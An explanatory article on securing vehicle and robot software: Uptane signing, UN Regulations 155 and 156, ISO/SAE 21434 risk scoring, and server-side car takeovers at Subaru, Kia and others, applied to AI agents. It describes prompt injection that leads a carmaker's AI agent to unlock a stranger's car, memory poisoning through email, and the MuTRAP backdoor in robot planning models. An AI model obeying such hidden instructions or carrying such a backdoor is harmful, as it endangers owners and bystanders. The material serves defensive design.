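Suppose a carmaker has followed the deployment guide, and an outsider steals the key the Director uses to sign its Targets statements. The outsider writes malicious brake firmware and signs an instruction to install it. If the brake computer is powerful enough to perform all of Uptane's checks, it looks for a matching description from the Image repository, finds none and refuses the firmware.

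The outsider would need keys that are not on any server to create that description. The guide suggests requiring three signatures out of four for the Image repository's Targets role, so even one of those offline keys would not be enough. The outsider also cannot appoint new keys, because that requires Root's signature. If there are eight administrators, the guide recommends that at least five sign.

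Uptane lets less powerful computers, such as one that adjusts the seats, perform a partial check that covers only the Director's Targets statement. If the outsider could also send messages on the car's internal network, the stolen key would be enough to install malicious firmware on these computers. An outsider who broke into the Director and took all its online keys could also instruct the car to install combinations of genuine software that don't work together. A carmaker should therefore reserve the partial check for computers that can do little harm, taking into account that any computer on an unprotected CAN bus can imitate another.

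Uptane greatly reduces the chance that one stolen key will endanger a fleet, but recovering from a successful theft may still require something like a recall. The administrators use the Root keys to revoke the stolen key. The guide recommends that the carmaker also consider calling every vehicle in to a dealer, because the small computers can't replace their keys remotely and a compromised computer may misreport what it has installed.

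### What the rules require

UN Regulation 156, adopted in 2020, makes secure updating a condition for approving new vehicle types in the countries that apply it. The manufacturer must have a software update management system, a set of documented procedures for identifying software versions, finding the vehicles an update is meant for and checking that the update is compatible with them. The procedures must also establish whether an update affects anything the authorities approved. An approval authority assesses the system and issues a certificate valid for up to three years.

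The vehicle must protect the authenticity and integrity of its updates. For over-the-air updates, the manufacturer must also show that the vehicle has enough power to finish the installation and can return to the previous version or a safe state if something goes wrong. If installing an update could be dangerous on the road, the vehicle must prevent anyone from driving it during the installation. Owners must be told about an update before it starts and, afterward, whether it worked.

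ISO 24089, an international standard from 2023, describes the engineering work behind this. It covers the organisation, the servers, the vehicle, the update packages and the campaigns that distribute them. Neither the standard nor Regulation 156 requires separate repositories or offline keys, so how well a fleet would survive the theft of a key still depends on the manufacturer. Regulation 156 also would not have helped the owners of KARR alarms, because the United States doesn't apply it and its procedures are for vehicle manufacturers, whereas dealers added the alarms afterwards.

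### Why encrypting an update does not authenticate it

Robot makers face the same problem but are not subject to the same rules. In February 2026, a security group called AHA! disclosed a weakness in the update process for robots made by the Chinese company Unitree, including the four-legged Go2. Unitree encrypted its firmware, but an attacker could obtain the key material protecting it. AHA!'s *CVE-2026-1442* (2026) classifies the fault as a hard-coded key and rates its severity at 7.8 out of 10. According to NVD's *CVE-2026-1442 Detail* (2026), an entry in the US government's vulnerability database, someone could alter the firmware and a Unitree robot would accept it as genuine. The fault appeared to affect every model the company was selling.

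Encryption keeps people from reading a file. When the same key encrypts and decrypts the file, as is common, anyone with that key can also change the file and encrypt it again, and the robot cannot detect the change. A digital signature uses two keys. The maker keeps a private key for signing, and the robot holds a public key that can only check signatures. An attacker who copies every byte in the robot will find the public key but cannot sign anything with it. Uptane therefore requires signatures and leaves encryption optional.

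To exploit the Unitree weakness remotely, an attacker would need another flaw to deliver the altered firmware. The severity rating is based on local access and some action by a user, and Debian's *CVE-2026-1442* (2026) notes that there was no publicly documented way to insert altered firmware without the owner's knowledge. But researchers have found several other flaws in Unitree's robots, and an attacker who managed to deliver the firmware would have met no further check, much as in the Jeep and the Model S.

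### The other things that change an agent's behaviour

A car's behaviour depends mostly on its firmware. An AI agent's behaviour can change even when its firmware doesn't, because its planner also depends on other files and on text it reads. Signatures are more useful for some of these than for others.

| What shapes the agent's behaviour | Where it comes from | What a signature can establish |
|---|---|---|
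| Model weights, the numbers a model learns in training | The model's developer | The file is the one the developer released |
| System prompt, the standing instructions for the model | The agent's maker | Nobody has changed the text since the maker approved it |
| Tool descriptions, which tell the model what each tool does | The tool's supplier | The text matches an approved version, provided that the supplier keeps versions fixed |
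| Skills, add-on packages of instructions and sometimes code | Anyone who publishes one | Who published it, but not whether it is safe |
| Stored memory, notes saved for later sessions | The agent, drawing on whatever it has read | At most, nobody has edited the notes since the agent saved them |

Weights and system prompts are the easiest to protect because a known company issues them as finished files. But if the model runs on that company's servers, the machine never receives the weights, so it cannot check them. The company can then replace the planner of every robot in a fleet without sending the robots an update.

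Tool descriptions can change in the same way if an agent fetches them each time it connects to a service. A supplier could provide a harmless description for the owner to approve, then change it a month later. The agent's maker can prevent this by recording the hash of the approved text and asking the owner to approve any changes.

Skills, like the alarms that dealers added to cars, come from outside the original maker and can reach sensitive parts of the system. A valid signature from an unknown author gives little assurance that a skill is safe. Uptane's division of authority would help more. The author could sign the skill, and a separate reviewer could sign a statement of which agents may install it and which tools it may use. A careless reviewer could still approve a malicious skill, but an attacker could no longer get one installed just by stealing the author's key.

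Memory is the hardest to protect. If an assistant reads a stranger's email and saves a false note about the household's habits, the stranger has in effect issued a lasting update. The note can influence what the assistant does weeks later, even after the owner has deleted the email. Signing notes can reveal later tampering but doesn't prevent this attack, because the agent would sign the false note too. It is more useful to record where each note came from, and to prevent the agent from using notes based on outside content to authorise any physical action. Owners also need to be able to read and delete what the agent has saved. Restoring an earlier version can be the best remedy for a corrupted memory, although doing the same to firmware is an attack.

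The combination of software components needs protection too. A maker may have tested its planner with one system prompt, one set of tools and one action gate, and a new model may respond differently to the old prompt. A signed list like Uptane's Snapshot could specify which versions were tested together, so that a robot wouldn't run a new planner with an action gate designed for the old one.

### A valid signature on a harmful planner

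All these measures can establish where something came from, but not what a model will do. *MuTRAP* (2025), a study from a robotics group at the State University of New York at Binghamton, shows why that matters for robots by building a backdoor into the language models that plan their tasks. A model with a backdoor behaves normally until a particular trigger appears in its input, then does what the attacker trained it to do.

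The attack has two stages. During training, the attacker uses an optimisation method to find several effective triggers and teaches the model to respond to them. The second stage takes place on the robot, after the altered model is deployed. The researchers tested the attack against multiple models and demonstrated it on a real robot. They warn that the threat "can be fatal".

Suppose a robot maker builds its planner on a model from an outside supplier, and someone has put a backdoor in that model. The planner does well when the maker tests it on ordinary household tasks, because none of the tests contains the backdoor's trigger. The maker then signs the weights, and every robot in the fleet checks the signature, confirms that the hash matches and installs the file. The robots now have the backdoor even though every check worked correctly. The Uptane standard explicitly lists malware inside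 a trusted package as out of scope.

Such an attacker needs access to the model or its training, which is much harder to get than an email address. For most owners, a malicious message is probably the more immediate danger. But a backdoor would reach every machine that uses the model. Because the fault is in the learned weights, nobody can find it by reading the code, as they might with ordinary firmware.

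Defences against a backdoored model have to check its behaviour. PROTEA, which researchers at Binghamton proposed in 2026, uses a second language model to judge whether a robot's plan is harmful. The same check applies whether a bad plan comes from a backdoor, a hostile email or an honest mistake. The judge needs to consider the plan's steps together, since turning on a stove is normal unless the robot has just put a towel on it. A judge built on the same supplier's model might share the planner's backdoor, so the robot's maker should use a model from a different supplier or add checks that don't rely on a language model.

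Signatures become useful again once someone discovers the backdoor. With signed reports of what each robot is running, the maker can find the affected machines and send them a replacement. If the safest replacement is an older version of the AI model, the robots will reject it as outdated, so the maker has to re-sign it as a new release with a higher version number.

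## Subaru and other car makers, 2024 to 2026: taking over the server instead of the car

When an owner presses "unlock" in a phone app, the app sends the request to the carmaker's server. The server checks the login and sends a command over the phone network to the car's telematics unit, the modem and computer that connect it to the carmaker, which then unlocks the car. An attacker who can get the server to send that command can unlock the car without hacking the car itself, even if the carmaker has signed all its software correctly.

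The researchers who took over the Jeep and the Tesla had to rewrite firmware inside the vehicle. Shubham Shah, whose background is in hacking websites, points out in *unlocking any car from X brand in most of the world* (2026) that all this hardware connects to a service that must be reachable from the internet. Around 2022, his frequent collaborator Sam Curry and several others examined the online systems of more than a dozen car companies. By Curry's estimate, the flaws they found would have let an attacker locate, unlock and start 15.5 million vehicles. PortSwigger's *Grand hack auto* blamed the flaws on the industry's haste to offer online features.

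Published records of software flaws show a similar shift. Researchers at the University of Gothenburg and Chalmers University of Technology in Sweden analysed 413 automotive vulnerabilities reported between January 2022 and September 2024, taken from the US National Vulnerability Database and checked against other sources. External applications had the largest share, at 36.2%, or about 150 flaws (Öz, *Your Car's Biggest Security Weakness Could Be Somewhere Unexpected*, 2026). These are the apps, websites and cloud services connected to a car (McRae, *Your car’s smartest features are opening doors for hackers*, 2026). Chips and embedded software accounted for 23.5% and telematics for 14.8%.

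The external share was also higher than in a study covering 2010 to 2019, even when the Swedish team applied that study's method to the new records. *Understanding the Changing Landscape of Automotive Software Vulnerabilities* (Basu and Staron, 2025), by two members of the team, had already linked cars' internet connections to the move away from purely embedded software.

These percentages describe reported flaws and cannot show how many cars an attacker could take over. The US government's catalogue of vulnerabilities that attackers are known to have used lists only 17 automotive flaws from the period. The study may also understate the problem with servers, because vulnerability databases mainly list faults in products that many organisations use. A default password left on a carmaker's own server is unlikely to appear in them.

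### Subaru's employee portal

Curry bought his mother a 2023 Subaru Impreza on the condition that he could borrow and try to hack it. At Thanksgiving in 2024 he asked for her login to the Subaru app and looked for a way to command other people's cars. He failed, and he writes in *Hacking Subaru* that the app's authorisation "worked really well".

He and Shah then searched for websites that Subaru had built for its employees, since he knew from other carmakers that staff tools can often do more than customer apps. They found an administration portal for Starlink, Subaru's connected-car service. Anyone with an employee's email address could reset that account's password, because the server did not confirm the request with the employee. The portal also asked for a second proof of identity at login, but only the web page enforced this, and the server answered requests without it.

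Anyone using the account they took over could find practically any connected Subaru in the United States, Canada and Japan with just a surname and ZIP code, a phone number, an email address or a licence plate. They could then start or stop the engine, lock or unlock the doors and see where the car was. The portal also showed the owner's home address, emergency contacts and vehicle PIN.

It also held a year of location history, accurate to within five metres and updated each time the engine started. The Impreza's history had about 1,600 points, which showed where Curry's mother had been all year. Curry had not realised that Subaru was collecting this, although the family had apparently agreed to it when they signed up for the service.

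To check that no hidden safeguard would stop a takeover, the two researchers tried one on a friend's car with her permission. They added themselves as authorised users and unlocked the car while she watched. She received no text, email or notification about either action.

Curry reported the flaw to Subaru shortly before midnight on November 20. Subaru replied the next morning and had fixed it by four in the afternoon. No owner had to install anything or visit a dealer. According to Curry, nobody had exploited the flaw maliciously.

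A better password reset keeps outsiders out of an employee's account but does not limit what the account can do. Curry notes that an 18-year-old employee in Texas can look up the billing details of a car in California without setting off any alarm, because such searches are part of the job. He doubts that anyone can properly secure a system that gives so many people such broad access by default.

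### Dealers, contractors and login servers

Five months before the Subaru work, Curry and four others had found a similar weakness at Kia. Its dealer website let anyone register an account with a dealer's powers, which included replacing a car's registered owner. Curry's *Hacking Kia* reports that an attacker could use a licence plate to take over a suitably equipped car in about 30 seconds, even if its owner didn't subscribe to Kia's connected services. Kia's owners received no warning either. On most newer models the attacker could operate the locks, engine and horn, and on some the cameras. On many older models the attacker could only find the car's location.

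Eaton Zveare of the security company Harness found that another car maker's dealer platform lacked two checks, and he presented the flaws at the DEF CON hacking conference in August 2025. The platform was for invited users only but did not verify invitations, and it did not check whether a new user was entitled to the privileges of the account being created. In *How I hacked over 1,000 car dealerships across the US* (2025), he explains that he could make himself a national administrator, with access to the sales, finances and customer records of more than 1,000 dealerships.

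With a friend's help, Zveare transferred the friend's car to a new account, then used the ordinary phone app to track, unlock and start it. SecurityWeek's *Flaws in Major Automaker’s Dealership Systems Allowed Car Hacking, Personal Data Theft* reports that he expected this to work on any of the maker's models since 2012 with a standard telematics unit. An attacker needed only the owner's name. According to InfoconDB's *Unexpected Connections*, a summary of his talk, the platform also had a function for impersonating other users, which bypassed their two-factor logins.

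In all three cases the attacker could use only the maker's own remote commands, none of which could steer or brake the car. The Russian security company Kaspersky found a more dangerous case when it audited an unnamed maker. *Grand theft telematics* (2025), its announcement of the results, describes how a previously unknown flaw in a contractor's public web application led to control of the maker's telematics system and access to all its connected cars. IT-Online reports that Kaspersky also found weak passwords, a misconfigured firewall and credentials stored where intruders could read them.

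That telematics system could send firmware to the cars, and their telematics units accepted a modified version. This gave access to the CAN bus and, through it, to the engine and transmission. Kaspersky warns that an attacker could have forced a gear change or switched off the engine while someone was driving. Code signing with a key kept off the server, as in Uptane, would have made this attack much harder.

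In November 2026, Curry and Shah described in *Hacking Two Automakers* (2026) how they had taken over the systems that two unnamed carmakers used to log customers in. They reported that they could open a session, the temporary proof of login that an app presents with each request, for any customer account on the affected servers. This gave them access to everything the owner's app offered, including the car's location, the locks and remote engine start. They tested the full attack in February 2026 on cars in the United States that they owned or had permission to use.

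The makers ran their logins on ForgeRock, a commercial product for managing customer accounts. The Hacker News' *Default 'admin:admin' Server Password Helps Researchers Hack Two Automakers* (2026) reports that an administrator console on the servers still had its default password, although ForgeRock tells operators in its security guide to remove or protect that console before going live. The researchers got past a filter that the makers had put in front of the console.

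The attack was also hard for an owner to notice. An attacker could change the account's email address and password without logging the owner out of the app. *Default Admin Password Let Researchers Unlock and Start Cars* (Mascellino, 2026) adds that the researchers could divert the app's notifications from the owner's phone. Neither researcher has said whether anyone checked for earlier intrusions.

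### A known caller and someone else's machine

The common fault in these systems was in authorisation, which decides what a caller may do. The server authenticated the caller, establishing who it was, but did not check that the caller had a right to command the particular machine. A Kia dealer account, for example, worked on cars that the dealer had never sold or serviced.

Several of the servers also did a poor job of verifying who was sending requests, which is how outsiders obtained staff accounts. But stronger logins would still have left thousands of legitimate accounts that could each reach the whole fleet. The login servers of November 2026 fit the pattern less well. Checking that the account owned the car would not have stopped the researchers, because they were using the owner's account. In that case, the administrator had too much power and could get into every customer's account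 with one password.

Shark's robot vacuum cleaners had the simplest form of this fault. Each vacuum identifies itself to Shark's cloud service with a certificate, a digital file that works like an identity card, but the service did not restrict the certificate to the vacuum it came from. *Robot vacuum flaw lets one stolen certificate run root commands* (James, 2026) reports that a certificate stolen from one vacuum could be used to run commands, with full control of the operating system, on others in the same region of Amazon's cloud. This exposed live camera feeds, maps of homes and Wi-Fi passwords. Unitree's walking robots have also had a cloud flaw.

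### What an AI agent's credentials should allow

An AI agent needs credentials to operate a machine through its maker's server, and the easiest ones to give it are often too broad. An owner who wants an assistant to turn on the lights may connect it to a home account that also covers the oven, the cameras and the front door. A maker might give an AI customer-service agent access to the same portal that its human staff use.

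Suppose a carmaker's agent answers email from drivers who have locked themselves out, and can unlock any car in the fleet. A thief emails it the licence plate of a parked car, with hidden instructions to unlock it. If the agent follows them, the server receives an unlock command from an approved agent with a valid login. Better authentication cannot stop this, because the server has already identified the agent correctly.

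Per-device permission would stop it. For each command, the server checks whether the caller may perform that action on that machine. The agent would start with no access to any car. When a driver logs in and asks for help, the server would let the agent unlock the cars on that driver's account until the case is closed. The permission has to come from the driver's login and never from anything the agent has read, or the thief could get access by claiming to own the car. This applies the earlier rule that a model handling someone's information should have only that person's privileges.

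Per-device permission protects a home assistant less, because a stranger can send it a message to turn up the heating, which it already has permission to control. The owner can still limit the damage by not giving it permission to control the oven or the door.

Short-lived credentials limit how long a thief can use them. A token that expires after ten minutes is of little use to someone who finds it in a log file the next day, whereas a permanent key, such as the one built into every KARR alarm, can work for years. The server must also cancel existing sessions when the owner changes the password. In the November 2026 case, the owner's session survived a password change, and an intruder's session on a system like that might too. Expiry doesn't stop a hijacked agent that is still running, because the agent can use its current token immediately and request another.

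Subaru and Kia did not alert owners when someone added a new user to their car, which would have given them a chance to object. An alert should go to the owner's previous contact details as well as any new ones, and preferably to the car's screen, so that an intruder who controls the account cannot redirect it. Owners will ignore alerts if they get one every time an agent dims a lamp, so it makes more sense to reserve them for new users, new agents and actions that affect security, such as unlocking a door. An alert may still arrive after a thief has opened the door, so it works best with a delay before a new user can send commands.

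A maker also needs limits on commands to many machines. An employee who helps forty drivers a day has no reason to unlock four thousand cars in an hour, so the server can refuse further unlock commands long before the total gets that high. Such a limit is harder to set for an AI agent, which might properly handle thousands of requests an hour, so tying it to the number of open cases would work better than basing it on a human worker's pace. For anything that affects the whole fleet, the maker could require approval from several people, much as Uptane requires several keys to sign important statements.

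Emergencies sometimes require a fast change across a whole fleet, as when Sprint blocked traffic to the Jeeps in 2015, but hardly any require a maker to unlock or start every car at once. The maker can therefore make it easy to switch off remote access for everyone, since owners can still drive without it, and make it very difficult or impossible to send lock or engine commands to many cars at once.

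### Fast repairs and large breaches

A maker that fixes its own server protects every machine at once. The two carmakers in the November 2026 case fixed their login servers and replaced the affected credentials within about two hours of the researchers' report. The Jeep recall took many months to reach most vehicles.

A maker can fix a flaw on its own server without waiting for owners to act, but it can still be slow. Curry's group reported the Kia flaw on June 11, 2024, and sent several reminders before Kia wrote on August 14 that it had fixed the problem and was testing the repair. A researcher reported the Shark flaw in March 2026, and it was still unpatched on July 17.

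A quick repair may also leave similar weaknesses elsewhere. In July 2026, months after the login servers were repaired, Shah and Curry got into Australian systems behind the same brands by another route. Publicly readable web code contained administrator credentials meant for a test environment, and an attacker could start from a car's number plate. A staff tool there gave employees access to customer accounts and cars with, in Shah's words, "very few restrictions". Shah does not say whether or when the maker fixed this.

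Until it is fixed, a server flaw exposes far more people than most flaws in the machines themselves. A KARR attacker has to stand near each car, whereas an intruder in Subaru's portal could have searched for cars in three countries remotely. Some of the harm is also permanent. Subaru could close its portal to outsiders in a day, but a stalker who had already copied a year of someone's movements would still have them. Keeping less location history would have reduced that risk before anyone found the flaw.

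Another advantage of central servers is that they can record every command in one place. Kia told the researchers that nobody had exploited its flaw maliciously, which would be hard to conclude from inspecting cars one at a time. The records help less when an intruder uses a real employee's account sparingly, because a few extra searches look like ordinary work.

On balance, makers are right to keep servers that can repair and monitor a fleet, but a machine should not carry out every command such a server sends. A car could reject any remote unlock command that isn't signed with a key on the owner's phone. The server would relay the command but could not forge it, so an intruder on the server could block commands but not open doors. Adding another phone would require someone to press a button inside the car, as the KARR researchers proposed for alarms. The button requirement would also have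 stopped the takeovers in which Curry and Zveare attached other people's cars to new accounts.

This would make some services less convenient. A driver who locked both the phone and the keys in the car, for example, would need help from the maker's staff to get back in. The maker could keep an override for such cases, limited to one car at a time and reported to the owner, but it would have to store the override's key where an intruder on the main server could not reach it.

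## UN Regulation 155 and ISO/SAE 21434: threat analysis as a legal duty

In countries that apply UN Regulation No. 155, a carmaker cannot sell a new type of car until a government approval authority accepts that the company has looked for and dealt with weaknesses like those in Subaru's staff portal. Subaru did not have to show anyone the portal before it sold cars in the United States. Carmakers do much of the work the regulation requires through a threat analysis and risk assessment (TARA). Many follow ISO/SAE 21434, a 2021 engineering standard from the International Organization for Standardization and the engineers' association SAE International.

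### What a carmaker must prove

The UN Economic Commission for Europe (UNECE) administers the regulation, though countries outside Europe use it too. Under UNECE's *UN Regulation No. 155* (2025), the authority examines both the company and each type of vehicle it wants to sell.

The company needs a cyber security management system, a set of documented procedures for finding, rating and reducing risks. The procedures must cover development, production and the years after production, until the last vehicle of the type is off the road. If the authority is satisfied, it issues a certificate valid for up to three years. It can inspect the company again at any time and withdraw the certificate, and the company may then lose its approvals for the vehicles that depend on the certificate.

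The carmaker must carry out an "exhaustive" risk assessment for each vehicle type, covering the parts, their interactions and their connections to outside systems. An annex lists threats that every assessment must consider, including staff who misuse their access to the carmaker's server, theft of the keys that sign software, and unnecessary open internet ports like the one in the Jeep.

The carmaker must also manage risks from its suppliers, whose source code it may never have seen. The regulation does not entitle the carmaker to that code, but the authority must refuse approval if it receives too little information to judge the vehicle.

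Before approval, the carmaker tests its protections, and the authority or a laboratory working for it tests a sample of them on a real vehicle. The outside tests focus on the risks the carmaker rated as high. This saves effort, but the outside testers may also miss a danger that the carmaker underrated.

After the sale, the carmaker must keep monitoring for attacks, including through data and logs from cars on the road. It must also respond to serious flaws "within a reasonable timeframe", though the regulation sets no number of days. At least once a year, the company must report to the authority on new attacks and whether its protections still work. It is less clear who enforces these duties once a model goes out of production. GlobalAutoRegs, a website that tracks vehicle rules, lists a request to a UN working party for guidance on that point.

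### Where the regulation binds

The duty applies to all new vehicles in the European Union from July 7, 2024 and to new vehicle types in Great Britain from June 1, 2026, according to *UN R155 compliance*, a guide from the car-security company VicOne. The rules in Great Britain cover cars, goods vehicles, trailers with at least one control computer, and quad bikes with more advanced automated driving, according to *Cyber Security and Software Updating*, a page from the Vehicle Certification Agency, the British approval authority.

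The regulation is less strict for older designs. For a car type first approved before July 2024, a maker that could not have developed it under a certified management system only had to show that it had considered security adequately. It could also replace a protection on the regulation's list with another if the listed one was technically impossible. These concessions also apply to later extensions of the same approval, so a car built today can still use a design that predates the rules.

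The United States has no such approval. Carmakers there certify their own vehicles against federal safety standards, none of which covers cybersecurity. NHTSA's 2022 guidance gives more specific engineering advice than the UN regulation, including on gateways, logs and limits on diagnostic functions, but it is voluntary. NHTSA's power comes mainly after the sale, when it can press for a recall, as it did with the Jeep. It then has to argue that a car already on the road is defective, whereas in Europe the maker has to show that a car is secure before selling it. Fiat Chrysler never conceded that the Jeep was defective.

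American drivers probably benefit somewhat from the UN regulation, because a company that sells the same model on both continents has little reason to design the model's electronics twice. The benefit is less likely to extend to servers and staff websites, which carmakers often run separately for each region.

The standard is also voluntary. ISO/SAE's *Road vehicles — Cybersecurity engineering* (2021) prescribes no particular technology, and Fowler and Maple (2022), in *Affected Vehicle Population in Automotive Cyber Risk Assessments*, point out that neither the standard nor the regulation prescribes one way of doing a TARA. The standard's requirements closely match the regulation's, so following it is the obvious way to prepare for approval. However, the standard leaves a carmaker's servers out of its scope, while the regulation puts attacks through those servers at the top of its list of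 threats. This difference matters a great deal after the Subaru case, because a company could meet every requirement of the standard without examining its staff portal.

### How a TARA works

An annex to the standard works through a headlamp example, which *Integrating of Attack Patterns and Threat Modeling to Support Security Analysis* (Marques, Villela and colleagues, 2026) describes in detail. The headlamps switch between high and low beam when a camera detects another car. The computer that controls them receives its commands over the CAN bus, and a gateway connects that bus to a navigation unit with Bluetooth and a phone modem.

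The engineers begin with **assets**, the things worth protecting. Each asset has a property that an attacker could violate, usually confidentiality, integrity or availability. In *Asset Identification and Impact Rating*, Bühl tests whether something is an asset by asking whether an engineer can complete a sentence that says which property of which element fails, what happens then, and to whom. The message that turns the headlamps on and off passes this test for integrity, because a false message could leave a driver in the dark. The example does not list confidentiality as a property to protect, because it describes no harm from someone reading the message.

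A **damage scenario** describes harm to a road user, such as a car hitting a tree at medium speed after its lamps go out at night. A **threat scenario** describes how an attacker could cause that harm, for example by forging the message to the headlamp switch.

The engineers then give each damage scenario separate **impact ratings** for safety, money, vehicle operation and privacy. Each rating is negligible, moderate, major or severe. *Cybersecurity Threat Analysis and Risk Assessment for Intelligent Connected Vehicles* (Xie and Wang, 2026) lists the criteria. Light or moderate injuries count as moderate, serious injuries that the victim will probably survive as major, and injuries that may be fatal as severe. A financial loss is moderate if the victim can overcome it with limited resources and severe if the victim might never recover from it. The standard's example rates the collision with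 the tree as severe.

An **attack path** is the series of actions that would carry out the threat. For the headlamps, one path runs from the Bluetooth connection through the navigation unit and the gateway to the CAN bus. The engineers rate the feasibility of each path, and the standard suggests three ways to do so. The most detailed adds up points for the effort an attacker would need. Breier and Hou (2026), in *Automotive Hardware Attacks*, reproduce the values:

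| What the attacker needs | Points |
|---|---|
| Time | Up to a day 0, a week 1, a month 4, six months 17, longer 19 |
| Expertise | Layman 0, proficient 3, expert 6, several experts 8 |
| Knowledge of the product | Public 0, restricted 3, confidential 7, strictly confidential 11 |
| Window of opportunity | Unlimited 0, easy 1, moderate 4, difficult 10 |
| Equipment | Standard 0, specialised 4, custom-made 7, several custom-made items 9 |

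A low total means an easy attack. Feasibility is high up to 13 points, medium from 14 to 19, low from 20 to 24, and very low at 25 or more. If several paths lead to the same threat, the engineers can rate the threat by the easiest one, since an attacker would choose it.

A matrix then combines impact and feasibility into a **risk value** from 1 to 5. Merola, Bernardeschi and Lami (2024), in *A Risk Assessment Framework Based on Fuzzy Logic for Automotive Systems*, reprint the standard's example:

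| Impact | Very low feasibility | Low | Medium | High |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Negligible | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Moderate | 1 | 2 | 2 | 3 |
| Major | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| Severe | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |

The standard also has an example formula:

R = 1 + I × F

In the formula R = 1 + I × F, R is the risk value. The impact, I, is 0 for negligible, 1 for moderate, 1.5 for major and 2 for severe. The feasibility, F, is 0 for very low, 1 for low, 1.5 for medium and 2 for high. A severe impact with medium feasibility therefore gives 1 + 2 × 1.5 = 4. When the results are rounded down, the formula agrees with the matrix in every cell but one of the 16. For a severe impact with very low feasibility, the formula gives 1 and the matrix gives 2. Using the matrix is more cautious, because a potentially fatal attack never receives the lowest risk value.

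The last step is **treatment**, in which the carmaker can avoid a risk by removing its source, reduce it with a protection, share it through a contract or insurance, or retain it. A company must record its reasons for sharing a risk, or for retaining one because of an assumption. Xie and Wang write that in practice companies reduce every risk they rate as medium or above.

### Rating a remote-unlock function

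The asset here is the integrity of the unlock command that the maker's server sends to the car. A thief who can forge the command can open a parked car and take what is inside. The impact is moderate, assuming the owner can replace the belongings without much hardship.

Published attacks suggest two main paths. An intruder could misuse a staff portal, as at Subaru, or rewrite firmware in the car's own electronics, as researchers did with the Jeep. The points below are examples, and another team could justify different ones.

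| Attack path | Time | Expertise | Knowledge | Window | Equipment | Total | Feasibility |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Staff portal | 4 | 6 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 10 | High |
| New attack on the car's firmware | 17 | 8 | 0 | 0 | 4 | 29 | Very low |
| Forged command after the maker adds phone signatures | 17 | 6 | 0 | 4 | 0 | 27 | Very low |

The staff portal is the easier route, so it sets the rating. Moderate impact and high feasibility give a risk value of 3. The maker could lower this to 1 by requiring a signature from the owner's phone. An intruder on the server would then have to break into that phone as well, which might take months of expert work.

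The result depends heavily on the damage scenario. If the engineers consider a violent former partner who gets into the car and waits for the driver, the impact rating becomes severe. The same forged command then has a risk value of 5 before treatment and 2 afterwards. Bühl considers impact rating the most subjective step in the method, because people who disagree about feasibility can at least identify the factor they disagree on. He recommends that companies keep a shared catalogue of damage scenarios, which would make ratings consistent across projects, though a company could still repeat the same error in all of them.

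The standard's four impact categories also leave out the number of vehicles affected, although an intruder in a staff portal could unlock one car or a million. Fowler and Maple reviewed 27 security incidents and proposed adding this number. Using British registration figures from 2021, they suggested rating an attack as severe if it affects at least a million vehicles and as negligible if it affects fewer than 25,000. On that scale, a flaw in the Ford Fiesta, with about 1.5 million cars on British roads, would count for far more than one in the Tesla Model X, with 6,104. The thresholds are rough and apply only to Britain, but the assessment of any machine that receives commands from a central server should include a similar factor.

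### The same steps for a home robot

A home robot does not need type approval under UN Regulation 155, though the EU's Cyber Resilience Act sets security duties for connected products. Its maker can still do a threat analysis and risk assessment (TARA), as researchers did for Google's Gemini assistant in 2025.

Suppose a robot cooks simple meals, reads the household's messages to find out what people want, and uses a language model as its planner. One asset is the integrity of the plan that the model sends to the robot's arms and the stove. If an outsider can change that plan, the robot might leave a towel on a lit stove and start a fire, so the impact is severe.

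The outsider could hide an instruction in a message that the planner reads. This takes less than a day (0 points), no special skill (0), only public knowledge (0) and ordinary equipment (0). The outsider has to wait until the planner reads the message, so the window of opportunity is easy rather than unlimited (1). The total is 1, so the feasibility is high and the risk value is 5. Even if the attack took an expert a month of trial and error, the total would be 11 and neither rating would change.

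Altered firmware, the weakness that AHA! disclosed in Unitree's robots, could cause the same fire. An attacker might need an expert (6 points), a month (4) and an opportunity to deliver the file that is difficult to get (10). The total is 20 points, so the feasibility is low and the risk value is 3. A maker with limited money should therefore deal with the messages first.

The manufacturer could avoid the risk by giving the robot no control over the stove. If customers want a robot that cooks, an action gate could block the command to light the stove until a person approves. A confirmation button on the wall would be a poor choice, because a robot with hands could press it. A prompt on the owner's phone would be better, as long as the planner cannot answer it.

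The gate adds another obstacle between the planner and the fire, but the planner is still just as easy to hijack. If an expert would need up to six months to find a flaw in the gate, the path scores 17 + 6 + 1 = 24, its feasibility becomes low and the risk value falls to 3. That is still high for a kitchen appliance, and some makers might reasonably decide to leave out the stove.

### Where the scoring strains

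The points measure how much effort an attack takes, and prompt injection takes very little, so almost every path that begins with a hostile message will have high feasibility. In that column of the matrix, the risk value depends on impact alone and is 5 for severe, 4 for major, 3 for moderate and 1 for negligible. The TARA still ranks possible harms, but its feasibility ratings no longer help engineers choose between them.

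The points also don't account for attacks that work only some of the time, such as prompt injection. A low success rate offers little protection if an attacker can easily keep trying. If a hidden instruction has a 5% chance of working on each independent try, the chance that at least one of twenty tries works is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64%. A maker would do better to estimate and limit how many attempts an attacker can make before someone notices.

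Feasibility ratings were unstable long before language models. A new attack on a car's firmware scored 29 in the example above. Once somebody publishes a working tool, a proficient person with the same equipment might need only a week, and the total drops to 1 + 3 + 4 = 8. The feasibility rises from very low to high although nothing in the car has changed. For an attack that could kill someone, the risk value rises from 2 to 5.

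Breier and Hou measured this effect for four attacks on car hardware by varying what the attacker already knew and how freely the attacker could reach the component. The rating changed for three of the attacks, and one received every rating from very low to high. Breier and Hou also found that the standard's other two ways of rating feasibility have the opposite problem, because their ratings vary too little. The simplest method depends only on where the attacker has to be. It rates any attack that works over a network as high and any that needs physical contact as very low, however well the maker has protected the part. The other method uses a formula from a common scoring system for software flaws, and it also rates every physical attack as very low.

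For remote attacks, the crude method might have served Fiat Chrysler better. It would have rated the Jeep's open port as high from the start, because anyone on the phone network could reach it. The detailed method could have rated it "very low" until the researchers published. Breier and Hou propose that engineers assume a component cannot resist a hardware attack until they have evidence that it can. A robot maker could sensibly apply the same rule to its planner and assume that hidden instructions will work until tests by skilled attackers suggest otherwise.

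A language-model planner also makes it impossible to list everything the machine might do. The headlamps in the standard's example are on or off, with a high or low beam. A robot with twenty basic actions can combine them into 20⁵, or 3.2 million, sequences of five steps. Whether one step is safe can depend on the others, as with the towel and the stove. No team can rate every sequence, so it is hard to see how anyone could carry out a literally "exhaustive" assessment of such a robot.

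The standard adds to this difficulty because analysts who follow it assess one vehicle function at a time. That was already a weakness in cars, as with the Jeep's parking assistance. The UN regulation requires carmakers to consider interactions between parts. But an agent's planner can connect any of its tools to any other, so these interactions are the main thing to assess.

### Do the standards assume predictable machines?

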